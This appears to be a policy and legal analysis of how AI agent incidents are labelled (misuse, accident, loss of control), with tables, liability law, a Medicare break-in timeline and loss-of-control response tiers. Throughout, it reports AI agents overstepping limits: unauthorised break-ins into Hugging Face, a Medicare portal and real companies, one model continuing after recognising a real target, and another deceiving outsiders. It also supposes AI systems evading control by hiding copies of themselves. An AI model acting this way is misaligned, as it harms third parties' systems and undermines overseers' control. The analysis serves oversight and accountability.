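Calling Grok's pictures misuse leaves out part of the cause. For most of the other incidents, too, at least one scheme leaves something out. The table applies five schemes to each incident, as if all five had been in force everywhere at the time. The EU column shows only whether the harm would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, not whether the company had a duty to report it. The MIT codes for Replit come from the AI Incident Database, and the other MIT codes follow MIT's published definitions. Most entries are judgements that no court or regulator has ruled on.

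| Incident | International AI Safety Report | EU serious incident | SB 53 | US control incident | MIT: main cause; intent | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's blog post | Malfunction, or malicious use if ordered | Unlikely | No | Only if nobody ordered it | AI or human; intentional | The label depends on an unknown fact |
| Replit deletion | Malfunction | Doubtful; data recovered | No | Probably | AI; unintentional | Only the US definition counts the broken ban |
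| German wiki | Malfunction | Doubtful | Too little known | Probably | AI; intentional | Limits crossed, little harm |
| Hugging Face | Malfunction | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | AI; intentional | Clear only under the US definition |
| Medicare portal | Malfunction | Arguable | Unlikely | Probably | AI; intentional | Break-in without known personal harm |
| Anthropic's break-ins during tests | Malfunction | Arguable | Unlikely | Probably | AI; mixed | Some agents knew the target was real |
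| Gemini and three companies | Malfunction | Doubtful | Unlikely | Probably | AI; unintentional | Faulty test or crossed limit |
| Visa applications | Malfunction | No | No | Probably | AI; unclear | Limit crossed, almost no harm |
| Police tip | Malfunction | No | No | Borderline | AI; unclear | Vague instructions |
| British government test | Malfunction | No | Unlikely | Probably | AI; intentional | Deceived outsiders, not the developer |
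| Espionage campaign | Malicious use | Arguable | Unlikely | No | Human; intentional | No place for the failed safeguards |
| Exploit_agent | Malicious use | Arguable | Unlikely | No | Human; intentional | Fully automated, but still misuse |
| Adam Raine's death | Malfunction; OpenAI pleads misuse | Yes, if ChatGPT contributed | No | Unlikely | AI; unintentional | Gravest harm, but outside both US schemes |
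| Grok's pictures | Malicious use | Probably, as a breach of rights | No | No | Human; intentional | No place for xAI's design decisions |

The International AI Safety Report's categories separate these events the least. Eleven of the fourteen count as malfunctions, including both a police tip that went to spam and the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 clearly covers none of them. Adam Raine's death could meet the EU's definition, but SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes and the US control definition is about crossed limits. The visa applications, by contrast, were probably a control incident but did almost no harm.

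MIT's scheme counts an AI's intent as well as a person's, so the Hugging Face break-in is intentional if the agents were trying to get in, which they were. A coder who looked only for human intent would mark it unintentional. American criminal law has much the same problem, with more at stake.

### Three recurring errors

One common error is to describe a case where a model crossed a limit as only a faulty test. In May 2026, the security firm Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise with Google's Gemini. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model had unintended internet access. Gemini broke into three real companies, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

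Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, concluded that the details pointed to human error. That fairly describes Gemini's case, but not that of every model Irregular tested. The firm told Sabin that the same security issues were behind similar incidents at other AI companies. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company that shared a fictional target's name, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. A faulty test cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued when Gemini stopped.

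Companies can also gain by emphasizing a model's capability, since a surprisingly capable model may be less embarrassing than a careless test. A Lawfare commentary points out that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. OpenAI's technical report in August gave much more detail about the containment failures.

Another error is to treat automation as loss of control. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described a model that had guided attackers into a water facility's control network and tried more than 2,800 credential attacks, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). People used the model to carry out the attack, so it was misuse, and measures against runaway agents would have done little to prevent it.

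Design faults also get filed as misuse. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family and X's warning to Grok's users both emphasized the user's conduct. A register that copied those descriptions would record the user as at fault and omit the company's decisions.

### Hacking law without a human hacker

The main American hacking law, the 40-year-old Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Prosecutors could easily meet that test for a spy who points Claude at a chemical manufacturer. But nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until the attack was over. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj,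 2026) traces the difficulty to the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing to imagine replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts. He said they would then read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. Companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in its present form.

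The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, came close to the question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops for users. Perplexity kept letting the agent visit Amazon's site after Amazon objected. The court ruled that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a person does the "accessing", not the agent, and overturned an order that had blocked Perplexity's tools, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Courts still have to work out which person that is. Perplexity at least had users who had asked its agent to shop on Amazon, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face.

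Other cases fall in between. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. He wanted a spot, but that doesn't prove he knew how the agent would get it.

Some lawyers think the companies' repeated incidents will weaken their defence. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it did not know its agents could do this. But knowing that a test might go wrong is different from knowing that an agent is breaking into a particular computer, and looks more like recklessness. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA is not easy to use for this,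 because its clause on reckless damage still requires intentional access.

The CFAA's best-known early case only partly helps prosecutors. Robert Morris released a program in 1988 that spread across the internet and disabled many computers. A court convicted him even though he had not meant to do that damage. But he had written the program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to attack only their assigned targets.

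The government has given mixed signals about enforcement. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warns that companies testing agents with reduced guardrails may face new criminal and civil exposure under Executive Order 14409, which sets enforcement priorities. But FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Under that approach, whether the FBI investigates depends largely on how the incident is labelled.

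### Negligence and the proposed new liability

Civil law offers a more promising route because a negligence claim does not require anyone to have wanted the harm. The victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that most civil suits would probably rest on negligence, and that foreseeability will become easier to prove if these incidents become more frequent. Kajunju's argument about repetition therefore fits civil law better than criminal law.

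A plaintiff suing over the Hugging Face attack could point to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safety filters and run models with offensive skills in a poorly contained environment. Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Becomes the Hacker* describes this as beginning to look like a failure of reasonable care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (Porcaro, 2026) goes further and argues for treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. In American law, this usually means that whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm even if they were careful, so a plaintiff would no longer have to show which precaution was missing.

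Even a strong claim needs a victim willing to sue. Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The victims of the other test incidents may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Regulators could act instead. The Federal Trade Commission might treat an unauthorised hack as an unfair or deceptive practice, one option Johnson describes.

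Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a law that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under the proposal, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

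Under the bill, a developer's liability depends on the agent's capability and the safeguards, not on who asked for the harmful act. This test is closer to asking whose decision made the harm possible. A developer could therefore be liable whether its agent hacked on a criminal's orders or on its own. Courts would still have a lot to decide about what counts as "reasonable", especially for tests that need the filters switched off. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

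### Who heard about the Medicare break-in

People can't sue over an incident or investigate it until they know it happened. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

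The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the program's files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The table combines these with dates from the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Dates are in Australian time.

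| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
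| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office and national cyber officials know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for most of the 12 weeks before the email, but after documenting the case it took at least 29 more days to send it. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. It also named four agencies its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

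The label may have added to the delay. OpenAI's email mentioned that one of its models had got in, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for such reports. Services Australia's staff then spent several days checking whether the flaw was real. A message that began by reporting unauthorised access to a government system might have reached senior officials sooner. The agency also added to the delay by waiting a week after confirming the flaw before asking OpenAI for details.

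Irregular told the AI companies about the problem in late July, roughly two months after the break-ins. Google says it contacted its three victims, but it publicly confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

### Measures that suit each label

Each label suggests its own set of remedies, and a wrong label can send effort towards a measure that has no effect.

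| Label | Usual remedies | A case in which they would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Account bans, identity checks, screening of requests, prosecution | Hugging Face, because the customer to ban was OpenAI itself |
| Accident | Engineering fixes, such as separate databases, working practice forms and closed connections | The British test, because better instructions about the target did not stop Mythos 5 |
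| Loss of control | Containment, ways to halt agents, retraining | The espionage campaign, because Claude was doing what its operators wanted |

The failures in the last column are only partial. Closing the internet connection would have stopped the British attack, and screening might have caught some of the commands that OpenAI's agents sent. But correcting a model's tendency to attack requires retraining, and a company that has classified the case as a test error has little reason to pay for that.

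Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether a loss of control is accidental or adversarial. For "accidental" cases, such as runaway interactions between agents, the paper recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and nuclear plants have emergency shutdowns. For "adversarial" cases, where an AI system is working to undermine human control, the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each with proper authorisation.

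A runaway interaction between agents stops once a circuit-breaker separates them, but a system that is resisting control can adapt. It may wait, hide copies of itself on other devices or persuade somebody to let it back in. The paper therefore adds a second step after containment, in which people remove the threat before restoring normal service. For an accident, this may only require disabling the mechanism that linked the agents.

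Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks, limits on computing power |
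| 2 | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

Filing an adversarial case as accidental could lead officials to reset too early. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in July, when it resumed its tests too soon after repairing the package server. Filing an accident as adversarial could do far more harm at the highest class, where governments might cut off electricity to stop an adversary that did not exist.

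Gruetzemacher's scheme covers only catastrophic events, and none of the incidents in the first table is that severe. Gruetzemacher also concedes that the two types can overlap. The paper doesn't cover detection or verification, although officials would have to tell the types apart during the emergency, with much worse evidence than OpenAI had in July.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for everyday incidents that doesn't require choosing a single label. It is based on aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's error. Investigators using the framework look for system factors (such as training), contextual factors (such as the task and tools) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). One incident can involve all three, and each may need a different fix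 by a different organisation.

In the Medicare case, the system factor may have been training that rewarded persistence, as OpenAI found for its agents at Hugging Face. The contextual factors included the missing safeguards, the agent's internet access and the flaw in the portal. The cognitive error, if there was one, was treating a request for research as permission to break in. OpenAI could work on its training and tests, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. Ezell and colleagues want categories to help investigators find remedies, and would let an investigator put a factor in two categories when the boundary between them is unclear.

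### A register with invented numbers

Wrong labels also distort estimates of how common each kind of event is. Suppose 1,000 incidents really consist of 600 cases of misuse, 380 accidents and 20 cases of loss of control. Coders misfile 5% of the accidents as loss of control and 30% of the loss-of-control cases as accidents, but make no other mistakes.

| Category | True number | Number in the register |
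|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 600 | 600 |
| Accident | 380 | 367 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 33 |

The 33 entries consist of 14 real cases and 19 accidents. The register therefore overstates loss of control by 65%, and fewer than half of the entries under that label belong there. It also hides six of the 20 real cases among the accidents. The share of entries that are real is

$$\frac{L(1-m)}{L(1-m)+Af}=\frac{20\times0.7}{20\times0.7+380\times0.05}=\frac{14}{33}\approx 42\%$$

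where *L* is the true number of loss-of-control cases, *A* the number of accidents, *m* the share of loss-of-control cases that coders miss, and *f* the share of accidents that they wrongly add. A small error in a large category can outweigh a large error in a small one. The accident total barely moves, so nobody would notice the problem by looking at it.

If coders also mistook automation for loss of control in 2% of the misuse cases, they would add 12 false entries to the loss-of-control category, and only 14 of its 45 entries would be correct.

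The same error rates can create a false trend. If people use twice as many agents the following year and accidents double from 380 to 760, the register will show 52 cases of loss of control, a rise of 58%, even though the true number is still 20. Even a correct total would be weak evidence that the cases were labelled correctly. If *f* were about 1.6% in the first year, the accidents wrongly counted as loss of control would offset the missed cases, and the register would show 20 cases, six of which were accidents.

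Registry staff who knew the error rates could correct the total. If *L* of the 400 incidents that are not misuse are truly loss of control, the registry's count of loss-of-control cases should equal 0.7*L* + 0.05(400 − *L*). Setting this equal to 33 gives *L* = 20. Staff would have to investigate a random sample of entries thoroughly to measure the error rates. The correction still would not show which entries were wrong, so investigators who wanted to learn from the six missing cases would have to find them.

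Officials form their views of the threat from incidents like these. Dozens of current and former US officials already see at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI, according to a survey reported in early September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked for the Defense Department.

The survey is evidence that influential people are concerned, but it does not estimate how often control fails. Official definitions of loss of control differ so much that two officials could agree about every known incident and still give very different numbers.

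### Reporting harm, or using several labels

A law could avoid wrong labels by requiring a report whenever a certain harm occurs, without labelling the cause first. The cause can be determined later. This suits victims, who often know what they have lost before they know who or what was responsible. It also stops a company from delaying a report by calling a break-in "misalignment". The EU's definition of a serious incident already works largely this way.

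Harm is a poor guide to danger, so a rule based on it would miss the German wiki and the visa applications. According to *Media Monitor*, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify under current state laws.

Another proposal is to give each event several labels. The Medicare break-in could be a cyber intrusion, a control incident and a failure of safeguards in one record. This would suit most rows in the first table, but annual totals would need more care because there would be more labels than events. Officials who needed one number would still be tempted to pick a single label.

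Sidhu and colleagues would object to treating every disagreement in that table as a problem. They argue that conflicting definitions cause friction, because a definition determines who has to do what, and that governments must eventually reconcile them. But nobody has to reconcile multiple taxonomies, because they answer different questions.

Separate schemes make sense for much of the table, because the EU's interest in harm and the US agencies' interest in crossed limits are both legitimate, and a single scheme would lose one of them. But having separate schemes doesn't excuse an entry that is wrong on its own terms, such as an OECD explanation that labels the Replit case "misuse". It also does little to help a company that must decide within days whether a law applies, since SB 53 and the AI Act impose duties based on their categories.

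### Provisional labels and near misses

Early labels are often wrong because the evidence arrives late. In July, Anthropic called its summer break-ins mainly an operational failure, and by September it had identified faults in its models' reasoning. A registry could mark each early label as provisional, keep it visible after any revision, and set a review date, since a company that likes the first label has no reason to ask for a review.

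Revising a label also depends on evidence that companies might otherwise delete. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools for investigators. Public databases usually lack the most sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning. Without such material, reviewers would mostly repeat the original guess.

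Incident records also need separate fields for different dates. Hoefer argues that the false police tip involved at least three different clocks. For the Medicare case, a record could show when the agent broke in (19 June), when OpenAI documented the break-in (by 12 August) and when it told the victim (10 September). A single "date of incident" would hide the delays between these events.

Near-miss reporting would add events that caused no harm. The think tank GovAI recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and encouraging early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. He argues that a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure. Such reports would be especially useful for loss of control, where serious cases are rare.

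Automated monitoring would not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring tools, reported 38.3% of incidents. A useful system would have to take reports from employees, customers and outsiders such as the wiki's moderator. It would also receive many trivial reports, and companies with better monitoring would look worse because they would report more incidents.

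Fear of lawsuits is a more serious obstacle. A candid report may set out what failed and when the company knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on those same developers to discover the risks, and favours strong regulation in advance.

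American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Similar protection could work for a company whose agent filled in a government form but never submitted it. It would be harder to justify if the agent had broken into a stranger's server, because the server's owner needs to know what happened and may want compensation. A company protected by a confidential report should still have had to warn Services Australia in August.
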